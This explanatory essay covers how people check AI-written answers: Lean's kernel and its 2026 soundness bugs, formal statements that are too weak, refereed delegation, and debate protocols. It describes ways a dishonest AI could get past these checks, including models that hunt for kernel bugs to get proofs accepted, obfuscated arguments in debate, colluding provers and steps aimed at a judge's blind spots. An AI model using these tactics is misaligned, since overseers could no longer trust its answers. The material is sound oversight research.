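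Lean's developers keep the kernel separate from the large, complicated software that helps people write proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this lets anyone extract a finished proof and verify it without trusting the tools that built it. The MIT notes class everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". Even if the search is flawed or deliberately deceptive, the kernel will reject an object of the wrong type. Its verdict therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on how confident the accompanying prose sounds, as a model judge's might.

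People relied on this before AI could write long proofs. The mathematician Peter Scholze said he had "small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs. According to a talk from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof without fully understanding it and made only minor corrections.

### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is still software, and it has had bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a fault in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying that they released a fix an hour after receiving a bug report. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could have used the fault to get any theorem accepted. In September, Lean's developers fixed three more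 soundness problems that AI testing had found.

One precaution is to run several kernels written by different people. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the July bug. But a second checker, like a second judge, helps only with errors the two don't share. Someone who wants to fool both can also look for a separate bug in each. Kumar demonstrated this with a proof that exploited unrelated faults in Lean's kernel and in nanoda.

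These failures are easier to manage than a model judge's errors. Programmers can fix a bug permanently and recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel, but they can't patch a judge's tendency to accept plausible mistakes in this way. A proof written in good faith is also unlikely to trigger an obscure bug. The danger comes from an author that searches for bugs, which a model trained to get proofs accepted might do. Lean's official guide therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones.

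For such proofs, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. The evaluator writes a file containing only the theorem's statement, and the author submits a proof separately. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, where it can't tamper with the evaluator's machine, and then confirms three things:

- The submitted theorem matches the evaluator's statement exactly, including every definition it depends on.
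- Each of the chosen kernels accepts the proof.
- The proof assumes no axioms beyond those the evaluator permits.

Weaker checks are easier to fool. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The security company had found an expression that Lean evaluated in two ways with different results. This gave a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The kernel wasn't at fault, and a one-line command that lists a theorem's axioms exposed the trick by revealing an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct.

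### Is it the right theorem?

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, but that statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

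That slip would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof can still go through. If someone accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and much easier to prove, since it follows from a case that Fermat proved. The kernel would accept a correct proof of it, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had been proved.

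Three large projects of autumn 2026 differed greatly in how much people had to read to rule out such mistakes. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was the easiest case because the theorem's statement takes only one line. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including proofs of about 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, already had a version of the theorem's statement, and comparator confirmed that Claude's statement matched it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

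Anthropic asked Buzzard, who had led a community effort to formalize the same theorem, to look at the result. Checking the proof required him to run its 13 million lines, though not to read them. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He then compiled the code himself and ran the standard checks, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

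The second project involved far more definitions. In mathematics, a group describes a set of symmetries, and the classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. To know that the final theorem is the real classification, someone has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. These definitions are in an AI-written library. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

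He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because the theorem is that the list is complete. If the code for the largest sporadic group, the Monster, described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that accidentally included too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so only someone reading the definitions would notice.

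In the third project, a statement really was too weak. In October 2026, OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The material ran to 1,147 pages, not counting the Lean version (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Five outside experts reviewed it. Their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

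The formal theorem that OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and on November 25 they reported that they had finished. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that no kernel could have detected.

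In cruder mismatches, the Lean code doesn't even state the paper's main result. According to Buzzard, this is true of about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did. However, the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

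### Does formal proof only move the question?

Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proof can solve the evaluation problem, because many important tasks are hard to formalize, a specification may itself be wrong, and using AI to write the proofs "merely shifts the question" to how anyone can verify them. They argue that if an AI-written proof is short enough for a person to inspect, the person could have verified it informally. If it is too long, people have to trust the AI system they were trying to evaluate.

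The last step is mistaken because it leaves out the kernel. Nobody has read all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, but people can accept it without trusting Claude. They need to trust the kernel, a small program that Claude didn't write, that other people can inspect, and that independent programs can check. As the bugs of 2026 showed, this still requires trust, but not in the system under evaluation.

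The objection about specifications holds up much better, and the Yang–Mills case is a good example. Formal proof changes what a reader must check from the proof to the statement, which is progress when the statement is shorter. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader has one line to check instead of 13 million, and for the classification, 5,600 instead of 43 million. But the amount left to check can still be large. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. If an AI system also writes the definitions, and only another AI system reviews them, part of the regress returns.

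The objection about coverage has weakened in mathematics. Marro and colleagues wrote that formalizing a proof often takes more effort than finding it, and that proof assistants need extensive human guidance. Since then, AI agents have formalized two of the longest proofs in mathematics in less than a month each. The Fermat project used about six billion tokens of model output, more than most evaluators can afford, but Anthropic's researchers also formalized Vinogradov's three-primes theorem in three days using three personal subscriptions. Both large projects followed proofs that people had already published, so they don't show how often a model's new argument can be successfully formalized.

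The objection that formal proof covers too few kinds of answers still holds outside mathematics and software. Nobody has formally stated what makes a legal memo sound or a summary fair, so a proof checker's kernel has nothing to check.

### A person as the final check

Without an answer key, a test or a formal statement, a person has to check the answer. Andrew Wiles announced the first serious proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians began an intensive review. About two months in, one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, at first alone and later with Richard Taylor, and published the corrected proof in 1995. The review found the gap, but it took months of expert time to check a single proof.

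It can also fail for decades. The classification of finite simple groups spans more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. When Axiom translated it into Lean, the company found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) calls it a key theorem in the classification and notes that the theorem is true but the published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

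Wiles's reviewers were reading the whole proof, but the decisive objection concerned one part of it. A person who only has to rule on an objection like that has much less to read. However, she relies on someone else to find the right place to look, and her ruling covers nothing else. An opponent can find that place and narrow the dispute, but people's rulings can also be wrong, so this localized check still depends on trust. It is the only check in the table that might still work when there is no answer key, nothing can be formalized and the whole answer is beyond any available expert, though it requires a task in which errors show up locally.

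### Which tasks have witnesses

Marro and colleagues call a domain witness-admitting if incorrect answers admit witnesses that certify an error and that someone can verify using only a local excerpt of the answer. An evaluator can test a task by taking a wrong answer, writing down the best objection to it, and asking:

1. Can a reader rule on the objection from the part of the answer it names, plus a small amount of fixed material?
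2. If the objection holds, does the answer fail, whatever the rest of it contains?
3. Would competent readers with different opinions on the subject give the same ruling?

It is best to repeat this with the subtlest errors one can think of, because the definition covers every incorrect answer. If only careless mistakes have witnesses, the fact that an answer survives the critics is weak evidence that it is correct.

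Mathematical proofs mostly pass. The value n = 40 refutes the lemma that n² + n + 41 is always prime, so a proof that depends on the lemma fails. The theorem may still be true, as with the Unbalanced Group Theorem. An evaluator who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a different witness, such as a counterexample to the theorem itself. Skipped steps can make a proof slow to check. If it says "clearly" where ten pages of argument belong, checking that step may take as long as reading the ten pages. Marro and colleagues also exclude existence claims without a constructive proof. If a model asserts that some number has a certain property but doesn't produce one, a critic can't refute it with a single example, because she would have to rule out every number.

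A program passes if its specification is clear. The witness is an input that makes the program give the wrong output, and anyone can check it by running the program. Some requirements are harder to test this way. If a program is supposed to finish on every input, waiting can't prove that it will never finish, although a critic can sometimes show that it has returned to an exact earlier state and so will loop forever. The requirement that a program be easy to use fails the third question altogether.

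A summary that leaves something out is a mixed case, because no excerpt of the summary contains the error. Suppose a model condenses a 200-page report on a drug trial to one page and omits that the trial stopped early because patients were harmed. A critic can quote the passage on page 143, and the adjudicator can easily confirm that the point is missing by reading that passage and the summary. This stretches the definition, since she reads the whole answer instead of an excerpt, but the answer is short. It is harder to decide whether the omission counts as an error. If the instructions asked for every serious safety problem, it clearly does. If they only asked for "a summary", readers will agree that omitting the harm to patients is an error, but they will disagree about many lesser omissions.

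Forecasts usually can't be checked when they are made. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2027, nothing available today can show that the figure is wrong. Even the outcome won't settle it, since events with a 70% chance don't happen 30% of the time. A long record is more informative. If only 40 of 100 independent events happened after a model gave each a 70% chance, the model was almost certainly overconfident. But that is evidence about the forecaster rather than about any single forecast, and it is available only after the outcomes are known. Critics can still find checkable errors in the reasoning behind a forecast. They might show that it misquotes a statistic, or that it gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and only a 20% chance by the end of 2028, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one.

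Ethical judgments fail the third question even when the argument is clear. Suppose a model concludes that a hospital should give its last intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients, because the hospital ought to save as many years of life as possible. If the model got a survival rate wrong, a critic can show it. But the main dispute will be about the principle. A critic might call it absurd that the principle would also favour a patient of 59 over one of 60 with the same illness, but someone who holds the principle can accept this consequence. An adjudicator who upholds the objection has given her own answer to the ethical question.

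## How an opponent reduces a long check to a short one

Two parties who disagree can find the one claim that an adjudicator needs to rule on, even if she trusts neither of them.

Alice and Bob have each added up the same 1,024 invoices and reached different totals. The adjudicator doesn't have time to add them up herself, so she asks both for their running total after invoice 512. If the running totals match, they must diverge somewhere in the second half. If they differ, they must have diverged somewhere in the first half, because both started from zero. She then asks about the midpoint of that half, and keeps halving until one invoice is left.

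| Question | Running total after invoice | Do the totals match? | Invoices still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 690 | Yes | 691 to 692 |
| 10 | 691 | No | 691 |

Each answer halves the disputed stretch, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so ten questions are enough. Alice and Bob now agree that the total after invoice 690 was 88,214, but Alice's next total is 88,564 and Bob's is 88,654. Invoice 691 is for 350, so the adjudicator needs only one addition to see that Alice is right about this step. A million invoices would take 20 questions, and a billion would take 30.

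The same search works for any calculation with definite steps. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) developed such protocols for a client who pays several servers to run a program too big for her own computer. She is guaranteed the right answer if at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the program's running time. They also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

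A program's equivalent of a running total is the entire content of its memory, which may be far too large to send, so the servers send a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the memory changes. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that, for the last step, one party supplies only the few memory cells that the disputed step uses, with evidence that they fit the agreed fingerprint. The adjudicator then carries out the step herself. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to fool her by finding two different memory contents with the same fingerprint.

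The guarantee holds only if one party is honest. An honest Bob agrees only to true figures, so the total that he and Alice accept just before the disputed step is true. If both are lying, they may agree on a false total after invoice 690, and the ruling on invoice 691 won't reveal it.

### Grading a model with one true label

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies this idea to choosing the more accurate of two models when true labels are expensive. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction requires making and imaging the proteins.

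In the simplest version, the evaluator sends a random sample of questions to two provers. Each prover claims what the true answer to each question is and what each model answered. If the provers disagree, she checks one disputed item herself and then believes the prover who reported it correctly. She needs at most one true label, while a direct comparison might take hundreds. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no better than the model it evaluates saves at most half the labels, but that limit doesn't apply here because one prover is assumed to know the truth and report it.

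The honest prover still has to obtain the labels. Canetti and colleagues have a protocol that picks a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher, in proportion, than the better model's, however rare the errors are. The evaluator still makes only one query, but when both models are very accurate, the provers may need exponentially many to find the questions on which the models differ. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol of this kind can avoid exponential work by the provers, given standard assumptions about hard problems.

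### Random checks and critics

An opponent shortens a check mainly by searching for the error. Suppose an AI-written conference schedule has to meet 1,000 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and violates exactly one. If the organizer checks requirements at random without repeats, her chance of missing the violation after n checks is 1 − n/1,000. She needs 950 checks to reduce that chance to 5%, or 2,995 if her random picks can repeat. If an opponent has found the violation and tells her which requirement it breaks, she needs to check only that requirement.

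The critic may have had to check hundreds of requirements to find the flaw, but its time is plentiful. By relying on the critic, the organizer gives up a guarantee. If a schedule passes 950 random checks, she can calculate how unlikely a flawed schedule was to pass them, but if a critic reports nothing, her confidence can rest only on what she knows about the critic.

Random checks do much better against a claim that is wrong in many places. If 100 of the 1,000 requirements fail, 29 checks are enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when someone can accept a model's claim on such checks alone, without an opponent. The claim and the records must stay fixed during the review, and the reviewer needs two figures in advance:

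- q, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, whatever the model replies.
- c, a lower limit on the chance that she carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, every check she gets wrong counts as a pass. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q)$$

She starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time a check passes. She accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. She rejects the claim if any check fails or if she runs out of time first.

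This works because checks don't raise a false claim's evidence value on average. Each check multiplies the value by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise reduces it to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the model adapts its replies to everything said so far.

This method works well for checking matrix products. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B. Computing the product directly takes 8,000 multiplications. The reviewer instead picks a random column vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes 1,200 multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time, so q is ½. With flawless checking, each pass doubles the evidence value, so it reaches 16 after four passes and 32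 after five, which clears the threshold of 20.

Allowing for mistakes narrows the choice of how many checks to use. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reviewer carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time and that the model gives an adequate reply 99% of the time. With five checks, the reviewer accepts a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. With four, the limit on false acceptance is above 5%. With six, the guaranteed acceptance of true products falls below their 90% target, because each extra check adds another chance of a mistake. They chose the 99% figures for illustration and didn't measure them in people.

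The method works poorly on a schedule. With 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, she needs 332 passed random checks, more than three times the length of the list. If she follows her own suspicions in four rounds out of five and draws at random in the fifth, she needs 1,663, because only the random draws have a known chance of catching a violation. A single violation in a schedule shows up in one check out of 100, while the matrix test makes any error show up in at least half of all possible checks. Without a test that spreads errors out in this way, someone has to search for them.

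### Debate and the tree of arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game that could also cover the many arguments that have no list of requirements or numbered steps to check, which are the majority. In this zero-sum game, called debate, two models argue before a weaker judge. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner.

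"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

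Every statement that either side could make, with every possible reply, forms a tree. With ten options per turn and six turns, the tree contains a million complete debates. The judge hears only one, which is enough if both sides play as well as possible. Bob will choose the objection that does Alice the most damage, so if she can answer that one, she could have answered the others. Similarly, a novice can't assess the moves of two strong Go players but can count the score at the end. The debate is weaker evidence when the players are less skilled, because Bob may overlook the one objection that would defeat Alice, and the judge would never hear it.

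Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with a fast, reliable program H. Alice's answer to a question q is right if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

This means that Alice can open with a statement that leaves her a good answer to whatever Bob replies, at every turn, until H rules in her favour. Without debaters, H can settle only questions that it can answer quickly. If one model gives it a proof, H can settle questions whose proofs are quick to check. With two debaters and enough turns, H can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which can take unlimited computing power.

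Counting primes shows how an opponent can save a judge from repeating a long calculation. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If Alice claims 78,499, she must also say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that range in two, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime. For primes of up to 100 digits, about 330 rounds would be enough. But Bob has to know the true count in each half to find the error, and no computer could calculate that for numbers so large.

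The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting, since the theorem doesn't prove it for real models or people.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. It can always win with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest debater whose computing power is unlimited.

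They also explain why an opponent is useful in principle. Computer scientists can verify a long calculation by questioning a single untrusted prover, but the general methods for this need an exact mathematical description of the task. These methods fail when some steps are human judgements, which a program can request but can't analyse. Two competing provers can still make verification efficient in that case.

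In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the adjudicator looks only at that step. For an AI-drafted contract, she would read a few sentences instead of the whole document. If the argument has T steps, each debater's work grows roughly in line with T, but the number of human judgements stays constant. This theorem has four main assumptions:

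- A person with enough time could check the complete written argument.
- The debaters can predict how people would rule on each step.
- People always give the same ruling on the same question.
- The rules allow cross-examination, in which fresh copies of a debater answer questions without seeing the earlier messages.

Without cross-examination, the debaters can use the halving method from the invoice example. The amount the adjudicator must read then grows with the memory the calculation needs.

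Another theorem does not assume that people always rule the same way. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at that study, and she wins if close to 75% of them agree.

Small errors in such probabilities could add up over a long argument, so this theorem limits how fast they can grow. It requires that changing the probability of every ruling by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K², whatever the length of the argument. In the worst case K is as large as T, and the protocol saves nothing. The adjudicator accepts right answers at least 60% of the time and wrong ones at most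 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens the gap between those rates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of this theorem in Lean. Two more theorems give similar guarantees when Alice has to produce the solution as well as defend it.

A constant number of rulings can still be large. By the protocol's formula, the adjudicator needs to rule on the disputed step about 20 million times even when K is 1, because she has to detect an error of about one part in 600 in Alice's probability. Proofs like this often use far larger constants than practice requires, so the figure isn't a forecast. But the theorem shows only that the number of rulings doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and that number may still be too large to be practical.

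### How little the adjudicator has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that an adjudicator has to read, which they call debate query complexity. They represent the calculation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The adjudicator reads which gate Bob means, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. She therefore never needs more than

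$$\log_2(\text{number of gates})+3$$

bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23.

The main theorem is that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the number of bits the adjudicator reads grows with the logarithm of the input's length. These problems form the class PSPACE, with some fixed extra information allowed for each input length. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, the adjudicator must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the adjudicator choose at random what to read hardly helps.

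The upper limit on the number of queries depends on the size of the circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic, as a general rule, in concluding that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries however complex the problem. With a trillion gates, the limit is 43. That is still very little reading, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a bit. A bit is also a much smaller thing to check than a step in a legal or scientific argument.

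### Flaws that neither side can find

When Bob challenged the false count of primes, he knew which half was wrong. A dishonest Alice can try to construct her argument so that he doesn't know which half is wrong. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers.

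Alice claims that a number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false, but neither can tell which without factoring the number, so Bob has to guess. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten, and he has to guess again. He would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach the factor.

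In this case Bob could show the judge the test result if the rules allowed it, but this kind of debate requires him to pick a false sub-claim. Many questions also have no such shortcut. The problem arose in early experiments, though nobody had designed them to produce it.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by requiring Alice to write out the full argument, which she can't do here because she would have to list more possible factors than there are atoms in the universe. But this requirement also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out, which are the ones where splitting a claim into sub-claims would help most.

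### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a starting reward that is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits her claim into sub-claims.
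3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. Later rounds are worth more points.
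6. When the claims are small enough, a person rules on one. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling and whether she predicted the direction.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime and splits the claim into 100 sub-claims, each stating that a different range contains no factor. One range does contain a factor, but neither side can find it. Bob says that her main claim is almost certainly false and that exactly one range contains a factor, so each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If she picks a range and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 points the other time. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know which range to avoid.

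However, an honest Alice can fail to expose a dishonest Bob. If the number really is prime, all 100 sub-claims are true, but Bob can give exactly the same probabilities. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks, he is off by only 0.01, even though he was completely wrong about the main claim. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it has to exclude arguments like this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true, and one chosen at random is false, then each sub-claim has a 1% chance of being false but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

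A conclusion that needs only a majority can be much more stable. Suppose a claim holds if more than half of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If 10 errors fall at random among the 40, each study has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

By the main theorem, if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, telling the truth earns her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims. The theorem also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. This limit doesn't require stability. An unstable argument therefore tends to lose whether it is true or false, so instability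 makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

The computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per level, q, because it includes the factor q·2^(3q), which is 128 for two sub-claims and more than 10 billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, and training would have to find him. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions rather than the verdict on any particular one.

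The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Sampling sub-claims and rejecting fragile arguments

Two of those three, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, led work on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case Alice loses, or picks one sub-claim at random to examine further. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

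To pick a sub-claim, Bob needs to give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Among all such weightings, he uses the one with the smallest overall total, ρ, which is the same quantity as in the stability condition. He then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing the sub-claims she got wrong would change it, so their total weight is at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

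If Alice claims that 40 of 60 studies support her conclusion, each of the 40 gets a weight of 1/10, and the total, ρ, is 4. Bob picks one of the 40 at random. If her conclusion is false, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a study she misreported. But if she claims that 50 of 99 studies support her, a single error would overturn the majority, so ρ is 50, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

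Over d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so 191 repetitions are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 60, an exhaustive check would cover 216,000 claims. An honest Alice whose arguments are stable and who can answer every sub-claim wins every repetition, so a single loss is grounds to reject an answer.

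These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, because they hold for each question separately and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that the method is close to the best possible for arguments whose bottom-level judgements are all about different questions. If the adjudicator and an honest Bob can only ask for human judgements, without knowing how people arrive at them, they need on the order of ρ^d judgements between them to catch a flaw in such an argument reliably.

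In a sense, this brings back the random checks from the conference schedule. A schedule that must meet all 1,000 requirements has a ρ of 1,000, so sampling won't work unless someone can find the violation. When one false step can't overturn the conclusion, sampling needs only a few checks, and Bob's main job is to stop Alice from using arguments that a single false step could overturn.

### What the guarantees depend on

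Every protocol here that uses an opponent needs at least one honest party capable enough to play its part. If Alice and Bob give the same wrong total, no dispute arises and nobody checks anything. They might agree to do this to save themselves the work. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes paying a large reward to whichever of them breaks such an agreement and tells the truth. Canetti and colleagues suggest that their protocols would often still work with two selfish provers whose interests are opposed.

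Payments and rivalry don't help if both parties make the same honest mistake. This is a serious concern for language models, whose errors overlap far more than they would by chance. If Bob is a copy of Alice, he may miss an error in her invoice total however strong his incentive to win. The theorems assume this doesn't happen, so evaluators have to measure how often critics find the errors of the models they are checking.

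The final check must also be reliable, because the whole verdict depends on one small ruling. If an adjudicator makes random errors 10% of the time, taking the majority of three independent rulings reduces the error rate to 2.8%. Systematic errors are worse. If the adjudicator misjudges only 1% of possible steps, but always the same ones, a dishonest Alice who knows which ones can put her false step there and win every time. The protocol therefore depends on the adjudicator's accuracy on the questions a dishonest party would choose, not her average accuracy. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether its results hold when the judge answers some questions incorrectly. Later sections discuss how well real judges do.

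Finally, either someone must be able to locate the errors or the argument must be stable enough for sampling to catch them. A mathematical proof usually isn't stable, since one false lemma can invalidate a 50-page proof. The prover-estimator paper suggests using software such as Lean to check the mathematical sub-claims and debate to check those that depend on uncertain evidence. If nobody has formalized the proof, its reader still needs a critic that can find the false lemma.

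## Running a critique protocol, from question to ranking

Marro and colleagues designed Critique-Resilient Benchmarking to rank models without an answer key, using the same models as critics. Each round, or episode, involves two models, a benchmarker and an answerer. The benchmarker writes a question, the answerer tries to write a solution that will withstand criticism, and the benchmarker then looks for errors in it. Every model plays both roles, and people rule only on disputes that the remaining models can't settle unanimously.

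### When an answer counts as correct

Marro and colleagues define a critique as a claim about a question and its answer, plus a witness that gives an adjudicator enough information to rule on the claim. A critique is valid if the adjudicator upholds it within a fixed budget of effort. The protocol treats an answer as correct if it is critique-resilient, meaning that critics have tried and failed to produce a valid critique showing that the answer is wrong or the question faulty.

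This kind of correctness is relative to the critics, the adjudicator and the budget. A proof that relies on the false lemma about n² + n + 41 is critique-resilient against a critic that tries only n = 1 to 20, because that critic finds no counterexample. A critic that also tries n = 40 defeats the proof. An adjudicator with only ten minutes can't uphold a witness that takes an hour to check, even if the witness is correct.

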